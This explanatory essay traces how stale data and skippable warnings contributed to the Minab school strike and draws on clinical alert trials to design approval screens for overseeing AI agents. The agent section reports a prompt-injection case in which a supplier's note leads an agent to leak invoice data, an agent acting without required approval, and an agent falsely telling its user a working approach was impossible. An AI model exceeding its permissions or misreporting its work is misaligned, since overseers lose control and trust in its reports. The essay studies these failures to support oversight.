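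In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the US government had neither directly accepted blame for the incident nor released the findings of its investigation. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. In March the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that CENTCOM had fired on coordinates from outdated data.

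Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

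The age of the data is also unclear. CNN's sources described the record as more than ten years old, whereas The Decoder cites a report that the imagery was seven years old. A picture from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the entrances and the play area. If reviewers had such a picture, its age doesn't explain the error, and they must have missed the change or never compared the picture with the record.

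According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, one analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. US senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". His letter is based partly on press reports, and the military has not published its own account of the note.

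Like the clerk's spelling correction on the drug list, a review without a new observation leaves the data as old as before.

### What the anonymous sources add

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) gives the most detailed summary of CNN's 7 July report, which relied on three sources. The warnings were part of the database that officers used to develop targets, and a senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list. According to Common Dreams, officers received warnings that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

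The pressure came from the top of the Pentagon, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Analysts had thousands of records to update and started with missile launchers, aircraft and other movable targets that most directly threatened US forces. They gave fixed sites lower priority and had not updated the record for the base beside the school when the war began.

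Xinhua and Harici report that the old target database and its planned replacement marked information that needed an update before use. Nobody has publicly described what this warning looked like, how many records carried it or how long a check would have taken. If nearly every Iranian record carried the warning, it would not have helped commanders decide which ones to check first. They may also have approved a long list at once without looking at each warning.

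The military also had the option of target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

### The part played by AI

The US military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other data, and can suggest targets. Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Some people initially speculated that AI was to blame for the school strike, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed how people had maintained the target lists. The base had probably been on a list people had compiled over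 decades, and the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased review, reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes, including outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but in his text he lists overreliance as one of several causes.

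Both accounts can be true, because people may have left the error in the record while AI helped the military plan strikes faster than anyone could check the records behind them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The officials' word "overreliance" could refer to this or to a specific check that staff left to Maven, and only the full report could show which.

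### The inquiry and the changes since

One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted the inquiry's findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until at least after the 3 November elections, and no release had been reported by early December.

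Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews revealed, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. A US official instead attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. CENTCOM has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so an error it flags could remain there, as happened after the analyst's note. It is unclear whether an old record now blocks a strike or only produces another flag.

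### Ways to make a warning harder to pass

CNN reported that commanders could skip the warning about the data's age. Designers can make such a warning harder to skip in several ways.

| Form | What the operator must do to continue | What it can add | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft stop | Dismiss the warning | A moment's attention | Dismissing it is quicker than checking |
| Required reason | Choose or write a reason | A pause and a record | People give whatever reason closes the window |
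| Second approval | Get another person to agree | A second judgement | The second person sees the same old data or faces the same pressure |
| Hard stop | Meet a condition, such as a new observation | A check in every case | Sound actions have to wait, and people look for ways around it |

Doctors dismiss most soft stops on drug interactions, and requiring a response does not necessarily help. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a standard passive warning or one that required a response. Both warnings were about combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with common painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the standard warnings and 25% of those that required a response, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

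A hospital can also require a password to override an alert. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues studied such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015). Entering a password adds effort and identifies the person who overrode the alert, but it doesn't require them to look at newer data.

Second approval works only if the second person makes an independent judgement. Suppose each of two people would miss a stale record with probability q, and there is a chance c that the second simply follows the first. The chance that both miss it is

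q × (c + (1 − c) × q)

If each person misses 30% of stale records, two people checking independently both miss 9%. If the second person goes along with the first person's decision half the time, they both miss about 20%, and if the second always does, they miss 30%, the same as one person alone. The strike lists already needed a senior officer's approval, but according to CNN's sources the senior officers were the ones in a hurry. A second approver would be more independent if the screen showed a current image of the site before it showed the first person's decision.

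### A trial of a hard stop

The best evidence on hard stops comes from another trial by the same group, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010). The alert was for prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either usual practice or the alert, which blocked the second drug with few exceptions.

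After 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57%), clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 in the other group (14%). But the researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

At the usual rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the stop prevented about 85 more, or roughly 21 for each harmful delay. Whether the stop did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which we can't tell from the count of orders. Some may have needed both drugs and could have taken them safely with extra blood tests.

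*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing. However, besides the four delays, it mentions that surgical-site infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic use in heart surgery. In both cases, a rule that suited most patients was wrong for some.

A hard stop for old data could cause less delay than the one in the Philadelphia trial. In the trial, a clinician who needed both drugs had to find an exception, because calling the pharmacy doesn't make two drugs safe to combine. A doctor stopped by an old medication list can clear the stop by opening the pharmacy record, if it is available and she has time to read it. If the pharmacy's system is down, the stop becomes as rigid as the one in the trial, so the software should change it to a soft stop and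 show why.

If operators can lift the stop by ticking a box labelled "I have checked this", it works much like a soft stop, because they can dismiss it with one click. It is better to require a new observation with its own time and source, such as a pharmacy record opened today or a satellite image taken this week.

A hard stop can rely on stale data. The Pentagon's "no-strike lists" are meant to prevent attacks on hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told TribLive that staff knew the list was out of date and that work to update it had stopped. The list does not protect a school that is missing from it, and a planner who relies on the list may assume that the school is not a protected site.

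### Making people think before they see the advice

A designer can also delay the aid's recommendation instead of blocking the action. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* by showing 199 people pictures of meals and asking which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw an AI suggestion with an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it.

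People followed wrong suggestions less often when they had to make their own decision, wait or click before seeing the AI's suggestion. They also liked these designs less. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A busy operator might therefore dislike the delay most when it is preventing a mistake.

A later experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI support. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

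The radiologists took no longer when they recorded their findings first, but they had no deadline like an emergency doctor's. People under time pressure have answered faster when they saw the recommendation first, so withholding the recommendation from everyone at first would slow many decisions that need no extra thought.

Having operators look at current data first may be more useful. Albergotti notes that reviewers who did not compare current satellite photos with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the Minab record. A screen could show the two images side by side and prompt operators to check whether any walls or entrances have changed before it shows the label "naval base". Operators would then spend the extra thought on whether the site has changed, which the old record can't show. The experiments above didn't test this design, which needs a recent image of every site.

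### Calculating a cut-off age

A stop needs a rule for when data are too old. Suppose that checking a medication list takes 5 minutes, and that acting on a stale one costs 50 minutes on average, in extra work and harm expressed as time. Let C be the cost of a check, L the loss from acting on stale data, and P the chance that the data are stale. Acting without a check costs P × L on average, so a check is worth it when

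P × L > C, or P > C / L

Here C / L is 5/50, so the doctor should check once the chance of staleness passes 10%. With C / L as the accepted risk, the rule for when to check from the section on true age becomes

cut-off age = −m × ln(1 − C / L)

where m is again the average time between changes. For the list that changes every 60 days, the cut-off is 6.3 days.

| Age of list | Chance that it is stale | Average cost of acting unchecked | Cost of a check |
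|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 0.8 min | 5 min |
| 3 days | 5% | 2.4 min | 5 min |
| 6.3 days | 10% | 5 min | 5 min |
| 14 days | 21% | 10.4 min | 5 min |
| 30 days | 39% | 19.7 min | 5 min |

Near the cut-off, it hardly matters whether the doctor checks the list before acting on it. An error of a day or two in the cut-off therefore makes little difference, and a hospital could round it to a week. Setting it at 30 days would be a more serious mistake, because a doctor who acts on a 30-day-old list without checking it loses almost 15 minutes on average.

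The calculation assumes that a check finds every change. If it finds only a share s of them, the threshold becomes C / (s × L). A pharmacy record that shows 80% of changes raises the threshold to 12.5% and the cut-off to 8 days. The threshold rises because a less reliable check brings less benefit for the same 5 minutes, even though it leaves more risk. Finding a better source is usually a better response than raising the threshold.

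Data that change slowly can still need a very early cut-off if the possible harm is great. Suppose, using invented figures, that a building changes its use once in 50 years on average, and that striking the wrong building is 10,000 times as bad as having to check it. A ten-year-old record would have an 18% chance of being stale, but the cut-off would be about two days. Every building would therefore need to be checked shortly before the strike, however reliable the records usually are.

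The ratio of the harm to the time a check takes is hard to estimate, and people will disagree about how many minutes of work a death is worth. But the designer doesn't need an exact figure here, because even if the harm were only 1,000 times as bad as the lost time, the cut-off would be 18 days, far less than the age of the Minab record.

### When there are more checks than people to do them

A cut-off is no use if nobody has time to apply it. The 5 minutes in the example also leave out any wait for the person who does the checking. Suppose one pharmacist can check 12 lists an hour and n requests arrive each hour at random times. If the checks vary in length, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from request to finished check, in minutes, as

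60 / (12 − n)

In the last column of the table, a check takes this long and the loss from a stale list stays at 50 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a finished check | Cut-off age |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 min | 13 days |
| 9 | 20 min | 31 days |
| 10 | 30 min | 55 days |
| 11 | 60 min | None: the wait costs more than acting on a stale list |

The pharmacist can handle 11 requests an hour, but the average wait is very long because requests bunch together at random. If more than 12 arrive an hour, the backlog grows until requests slow down. At 30 an hour, 144 lists would be waiting after eight hours. Before enforcing a cut-off, a hospital should therefore estimate how many lists it will stop.

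A higher cut-off also reduces the number of requests, so the real system would end up somewhere between these rows. The table counts a minute of waiting as equal to a minute of work, which overstates the harm of waiting if the doctor can see another patient meanwhile and understates it if the patient is bleeding.

When there are too many requests, the pharmacist will prevent the most harm by first checking the lists with the highest P × L per minute of checking, rather than taking them in order of arrival. A 30-day-old list for a patient on warfarin should go ahead of a 60-day-old list of vitamins.

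#### Leaving the unchecked cases until later

If staff follow the table, they will check less and act on older data as the queue grows, which is what the commanders did by CNN's account. This is reasonable when the worst result is 50 minutes of extra work, but dangerous when the harm is grave and irreversible. In that case, the operator should consider a third option, postponing the action until someone has checked the data.

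The analysts had good reason to update missile launchers first, because launchers can move within hours and they threatened US forces directly. But targets that were a low priority to check should also have been a low priority to strike. A naval base will still be in the same place next week, so the military could have kept it off the first day's list and updated its record later.

Commanders may object that a first strike relies on surprise. Once a war has begun, people leave bases and ships sail, so a delay can make a strike less effective even if the buildings are still there. That is a reason to check the most valuable fixed sites before the war, but it doesn't justify striking all of them unchecked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires of an attacker.

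The checking would have taken a large but conceivable amount of work. If an analyst needed 30 minutes, which is a guess, to compare old and new images of a site, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. Checking the full list would have taken longer, because it had more sites than were struck on the first day. The military could also have spread the work over the weeks before the war, if it had recent enough images.

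The system's default determines what happens when there is no time to check a record. If unchecked records stay on a target list, any shortage of analysts leads to more strikes based on them. Removing those records until someone checks them would delay strikes instead. For medication lists, keeping unchecked records is often better because patients need their drugs. A hospital could still remove unchecked records for the few drugs that do serious harm when ordered by mistake but little harm when given an hour late.

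### Who may override, and what to record

Who should be able to override a stop depends on whether it is more dangerous to wait or to act on old data. A doctor treating an unconscious patient should be able to override the stop immediately and explain later, because finding a second person could cause the kind of delay that ended the Philadelphia trial. For a strike on a fixed site, where waiting is usually safer, the decision could go to someone who isn't judged by the number of targets produced.

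CENTCOM had a team of specialists in civilian harm who might have filled such a role. Harici reports that, according to CNN's sources, cuts before the war reduced the team from ten people to one. A CENTCOM spokesman denied to TribLive that only one person was doing the work, but did not say how many were.

An override should also apply to only one item at a time. If a commander can lift the stop for a whole list, each target takes almost no effort to approve, and the age of each record no longer affects the decision. If a doctor overrides the stop for one patient, it should still apply to the next. In an emergency with too many cases to override individually, someone senior could suspend the stop for everyone, but the suspension should end automatically after a few hours.

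A useful record of an override includes the age of the data at the time, who went ahead, why, and any newer source they tried. For the drug list, it might read "List 31 days old; pharmacy system down; patient unconscious; Dr Lee, 02:14". Someone should add what the next check found, since the reason alone doesn't show whether the decision turned out well. CNN's sources didn't say whether the target database kept such records.

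The hospital can use these records to correct the cut-off. If lists change every 60 days on average, about 39 of every 100 lists that are 30 days old should be stale. If later checks found that 60 of 100 such lists were stale, the average time between changes would be about 33 days, and the cut-off would fall from 6.3 days to 3.4. Doctors may override more often for very sick patients, whose drugs change faster, so the hospital should also check a random sample of other lists before it changes the rule for everyone.

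An unanswered concern about a target could also be a reason to block an action, whatever the record's age. In his letter, Kaine asked what formal procedures the military has for analysts to report concerns about a target, and for others to review the target afterwards. A system could block the action whenever a concern is open, until a named person has resolved it with a new observation. Few records would have an open concern, so this block would interrupt operators far less often than one based on age, and each interruption would have a specific reason. It would have held back the Minab record from 2019, but only if the analyst's tool had been connected to the target database.

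## Designing approval screens for people who oversee AI agents

A commander who approves a long list of targets can't examine the record behind each one. People who oversee AI agents have a similar problem, usually with less at stake. The agent pauses before it sends a message, changes a record, spends money or runs a command, and the overseer chooses "allow" or "deny".

Overseers approve nearly all of the requests AI agents send them, and in a test with more than 1,000 people they also approved most of the dangerous ones. Screens that show more of the agent's work help people catch more bad actions, but take longer to read. None of the experiments described here tested showing the age of the agent's data. Agents often lose the dates and sources of their data before they ask for approval, so designers have to preserve this information for the screen to show it.

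### What the overseer sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A doctor who reads a drug recommendation makes one decision about one patient, but someone overseeing an AI agent may get dozens of requests in a session, each only the latest step in a longer task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary,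 so nothing in the request reveals the problem, which arose several steps earlier.

Old data can cause the same difficulty. The approval request "Renew this prescription" looks routine whether the dose came from this morning's consultation or from a list nobody has checked for a month. The agent may have taken the dose from a database, a web page, another agent's report or its own notes, and an ordinary approval request doesn't show which.

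Some agent actions never reach the overseer for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most asked for permission often. But the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval", and ChatGPT's browsing agent gave users no way to set permissions for its browser. Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between frequent requests and an AI reviewer they have little control over.

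### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't show that users are careless. To test how well people review requests, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

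An AI model that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the model allowed, so also blocking those would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%. In August 2026 Anthropic made this automatic review the default for most Claude Code subscribers.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The automatic review also checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. A prescription renewal based on an old list is none of these, so the model's 89% is weak evidence of how well it would catch stale data.

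Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that people may give more thought to one plan than to 20 separate commands, although the difference could also arise because a plan contains more choices to disagree with. The plan screen could list the records the agent would use, with their dates.

#### What changes with experience

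Experienced users approve fewer individual steps. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. People who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to reach 750 sessions, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9% compared with 5% for newer users), according to the online wiki jc-aiwiki.

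Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these users interrupt the agent when something seems unusual. That may work well when an agent is visibly going wrong. But an outdated dose looks like a current one, so an overseer who waits for something unusual has no reason to step in.

#### People outside software

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action, another saw only those that an AI reviewer referred to them, and a third began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

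| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests seen | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 18 | 142 s |
| AI reviewer first | 54% | 10 | 120 s |
| Own standing rules | 40% | 11 | 129 s |

The standing rules gave the least protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment, which slightly weakens the comparison.

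The people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, which is long enough to read a date but leaves little time to act on it.

They also caught far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is probably partly because seven of Yan's 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. The frequency of stale data will usually be closer to that in Anthropic's test. Fatigue also plays a part. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, how much time they had and how tired they were.

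### Screens that show more of the agent's work

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four approval screens to review 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Adds the exact details, such as file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
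| Adds the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last screen had the same facts as the third, but a sentence above the buttons connected them: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." People decided faster with that sentence. They also approved fewer unsafe requests, but this difference was uncertain, with the adjusted estimate ranging from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

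An approval screen could show a sentence about old data, such as "This dose comes from a list last checked on 1 March." An overseer could also find that date by reading a 12-step log, but would first have to suspect that the date mattered.

More detail can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed.

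The second study compared three summaries of the agent's finished work. When the answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text that linked to sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. People who wrongly accepted an answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process with outdated data.

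The third study tested a new screen that added requirements, assumptions and links to the full log. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 on the old screen, but overall accuracy hardly changed (77% of judgements were right, compared with 73%). When people wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the higher confidence. Designers should therefore not put a green tick beside a date merely because the agent found it.

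Participants in these studies liked seeing what the agent had assumed or failed to find. An approval screen could also show when a date is missing, for example "No record of when anyone last checked this address".

### How an agent loses dates and sources

#### Summaries

An agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the software usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose specific numbers and exceptions to general rules first. "The patient takes metoprolol, 50 mg, according to the list checked on 1 March" can easily become "The patient takes metoprolol."

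Summaries can lose an approval's history too. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), agents wrote summaries for successors that continued their work. In 24 of 120 runs, the successor took an action that nobody had authorised, which it never did when it had the full history. In the clearest cases, someone had granted an approval and later withdrawn it, and the summary left out the withdrawal. When the researchers neutralised the unsupported sentences, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7. The improvement all came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, so other models may make this mistake less often.

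An agent may also give a false account of its own earlier work. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a programming agent that found a way to do exactly what its user wanted. After its context was compacted, the agent built a workaround instead and told the user that the original approach was impossible. An overseer who asks such an agent where a dose came from may get a plausible answer that doesn't match what happened.

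Designers can tell the agent to keep dates when it summarizes. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces summary instructions with a heading for exact values, including dates and times. But a date such as "1 March" is useful only if it stays attached to the drug list, and operators can't tell which fact a date belongs to when it appears in a separate list.

#### Stored notes

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and these notes can become outdated. *PACMI* (2026) explains why searching for relevant notes doesn't solve this. A note on where a patient lives is just as relevant to a delivery after she moves, so the agent still retrieves it.

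Often nobody tells the agent that a note is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could infer this. In one example, a user cycles to work, later mentions a broken leg, and then asks for help with the week's commute. The best model tested handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. Systems often retrieved the newer fact but failed to act on it.

A wrong date on data can do more harm than no date. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small models a task such as booking a meeting room. The prompt contained the right room from a calendar and an outdated note with the wrong one. The largest model ignored a plain outdated note every time, but followed it every time when the researchers made it look newer than the calendar and more trustworthy in other ways. Dating the note just one day after the calendar caused most of the effect.

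An agent that rewrites an old note and stamps it with today's date can later mistake the old facts for current ones. The original date should stay attached to each fact, as it should when doctors paste old text into new notes.

#### One agent's output as another's source

Agents increasingly pass work to one another. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) gave chains of five agents claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each agent wrote a "verified summary" for the next, although none of them could verify anything. When all five agents used the same model, 63% of the claims kept their meaning to the end of the chain. When each used a different model, only 31% did, and 21% ended up contradicting the original claim.

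In the same-model chains, the share of claims that kept their meaning rose to 97% when agents passed along a structured record with each claim, giving its source and level of support. The structure may explain part of this rise, because it gave each agent a separate field for the claim that it could copy. Agents returned only 84% to 94% of the records intact at each stage. If only the agents had kept the records, and damage at each stage were independent, about 60% would have survived all five stages. Ordinary software should therefore store the dates and sources, so that agents can read but not change them.

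An agent may recognise a weak source and still fail to pass on a warning. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models several web pages that repeated a claim from one unreliable origin. When asked directly, the older model GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 such cases correctly. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own judgement as a label reduced this to 3. Some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, almost never presented these claims as established even without a label.

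A label stating the conclusion worked better than the raw evidence. The model that most often presented claims as established by mistake still did so for 22 claims in 30 cases after it received a map of which page cited which. It made no such mistakes when it received the conclusion instead. People with little time may also benefit from a sentence that states what the history means, with the full record one click away.

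According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, reliably tracing individual claims through a long agent run is an open problem. Tracing one important input is easier and is enough for many approval screens.

### A screen for changing a patient's record

Suppose the clinic from the opening example uses an agent to handle prescription renewals. On 1 April, the agent submits a request to renew metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, for a patient named Anna Reed. Her cardiologist stopped the drug on 10 March, and the dose in the request comes from the clinic's outdated list.

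The screen should first show the drug, the dose, the patient and the pharmacy that will receive the order. The software should take these details from the order it is about to send, because the agent's description may not match that order.

#### Choosing the input to show

The request depends on many pieces of data, and reading a date for each would take too long, so the designer needs to pick out the one most likely to make the action harmful. The inputs can be ranked as in the pharmacist's queue, by multiplying the chance that each is stale by the loss if it is. The figures below are invented, except for the chance that the drug list is stale, which is based on the earlier assumption that such a list changes every 60 days on average.

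| Input | Age | Chance that it is stale | Loss if stale | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and dose | 31 days | 40% | 50 min | 20 min |
| Patient's pharmacy | 200 days | 10% | 10 min | 1 min |
| Kidney test | 2 days | 39% | None for this drug | 0 |
| Date of birth | 10 years | 0% | 50 min | 0 |

The drug list comes first. The kidney test is about as likely to be out of date, but the metoprolol dose doesn't depend on it.

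The clinic can do this ranking once for each type of action, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to show. The screen for a renewal would always show the date of the drug list. For an agent that handles a shop's customer records, the screen for a refund might show when the system last checked the payment, and the screen for a change of address might show the customer's own message.

#### Writing the date, flag and refresh

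The finished request could look like this:

> Renew metoprolol 50 mg, twice a day, for Anna Reed. Send to Hill Street Pharmacy.
>
> Dose from the clinic's drug list. A nurse last checked it with the patient on 1 March (31 days ago).
>
> Older than the clinic's 6-day limit.
>
> [Check pharmacy and newer notes] [Decline] [Approve and give a reason]

The second line gives both the date and the age, for the reasons covered in the section on formats, and identifies the observation the data came from. "Source: patient database" would be true but nearly useless, because the database may contain anything from a nurse's interview to a guess. If the agent took the dose from its own note, the line should also give the note's source: "From the agent's note of 30 March, based on the clinic's list of 1 March."

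The third line appears only when the list is past its cut-off, which the clinic calculates from how often lists change and how serious a mistake would be. If the system doesn't know the date, the line should read "Date of last check unknown", and the software should treat the data as too old. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' screen similarly has a separate result for missing evidence, which it doesn't treat as safe.

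The first button starts the check in one step. It comes first because the overseer should check before approving, and checking has to be nearly as quick as approving or people will skip it. The software should fetch the newer records itself and show the relevant words with their date, because the date may disappear again if the agent summarises them. In this case the overseer would see "Cardiology note, 10 March: metoprolol stopped", and the software would withdraw the request.

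Often the check finds nothing new. The screen should then show "No change found in pharmacy record or notes, 1 April, 14:02" and keep the line about 1 March, because opening a record is not the same as asking the patient. The result is still useful. If the check finds 80% of changes, the chance that the list is stale falls from 40% to

0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 12%

An overseer could reasonably approve the renewal at that point, or ask someone to call the patient first if the drug is dangerous.

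No experiment described here tested this screen. The refresh button is new. The sentence about origin resembles the combined statement that Hossain and colleagues tested, but their results concerned forbidden data transfers.

### Working through 60 requests an hour

A stale-data flag that seems sensible on a single request may become a nuisance to an overseer who gets 60 requests an hour. Suppose 3 of those requests rest on stale data, and the flag catches 95% of them but also appears on 10% of the other 57.

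| | Stale data | Current data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.85 | 5.70 | 8.55 |
| Not flagged | 0.15 | 51.30 | 51.45 |
| All requests | 3 | 57 | 60 |

The flag appears eight or nine times an hour and is right one time in three (2.85 / 8.55). It wrongly flags only one current request in ten, but most flags are false alarms because current requests are much more common than stale ones. Still, a flagged request has a 33% chance of resting on stale data, compared with 5% for all requests and about 0.3% for unflagged ones.

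Flags that are right one time in three are good by the standards of hospital alerts, but whether that is good enough depends on what the overseer has to do to check each one. The flags add about a minute and a half of checking per hour if each requires a 10-second refresh, but 34 minutes if each requires a four-minute phone call.

Detailed requests also take longer to read. At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reading 60 short requests would take about 16 minutes, and reading 60 detailed ones would take about 33. Using the detailed screen only for flagged requests would bring the total to about 19 minutes. The true totals would be higher because a median doesn't reflect how long the slow cases take.

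An age limit alone may not produce a flag this accurate, because a drug list that has just passed six days has only about a 10% chance of being stale. By the same formula, flagged lists would have to be about 24 days old on average for one in three to be stale. The clinic could improve the flag by looking for signs of change, such as a visit to another doctor since the last check.

| Change to the example | Flags per hour | Share that are right |
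|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 33% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 2% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Only 1 request an hour rests on stale data | 6.9 | 14% |

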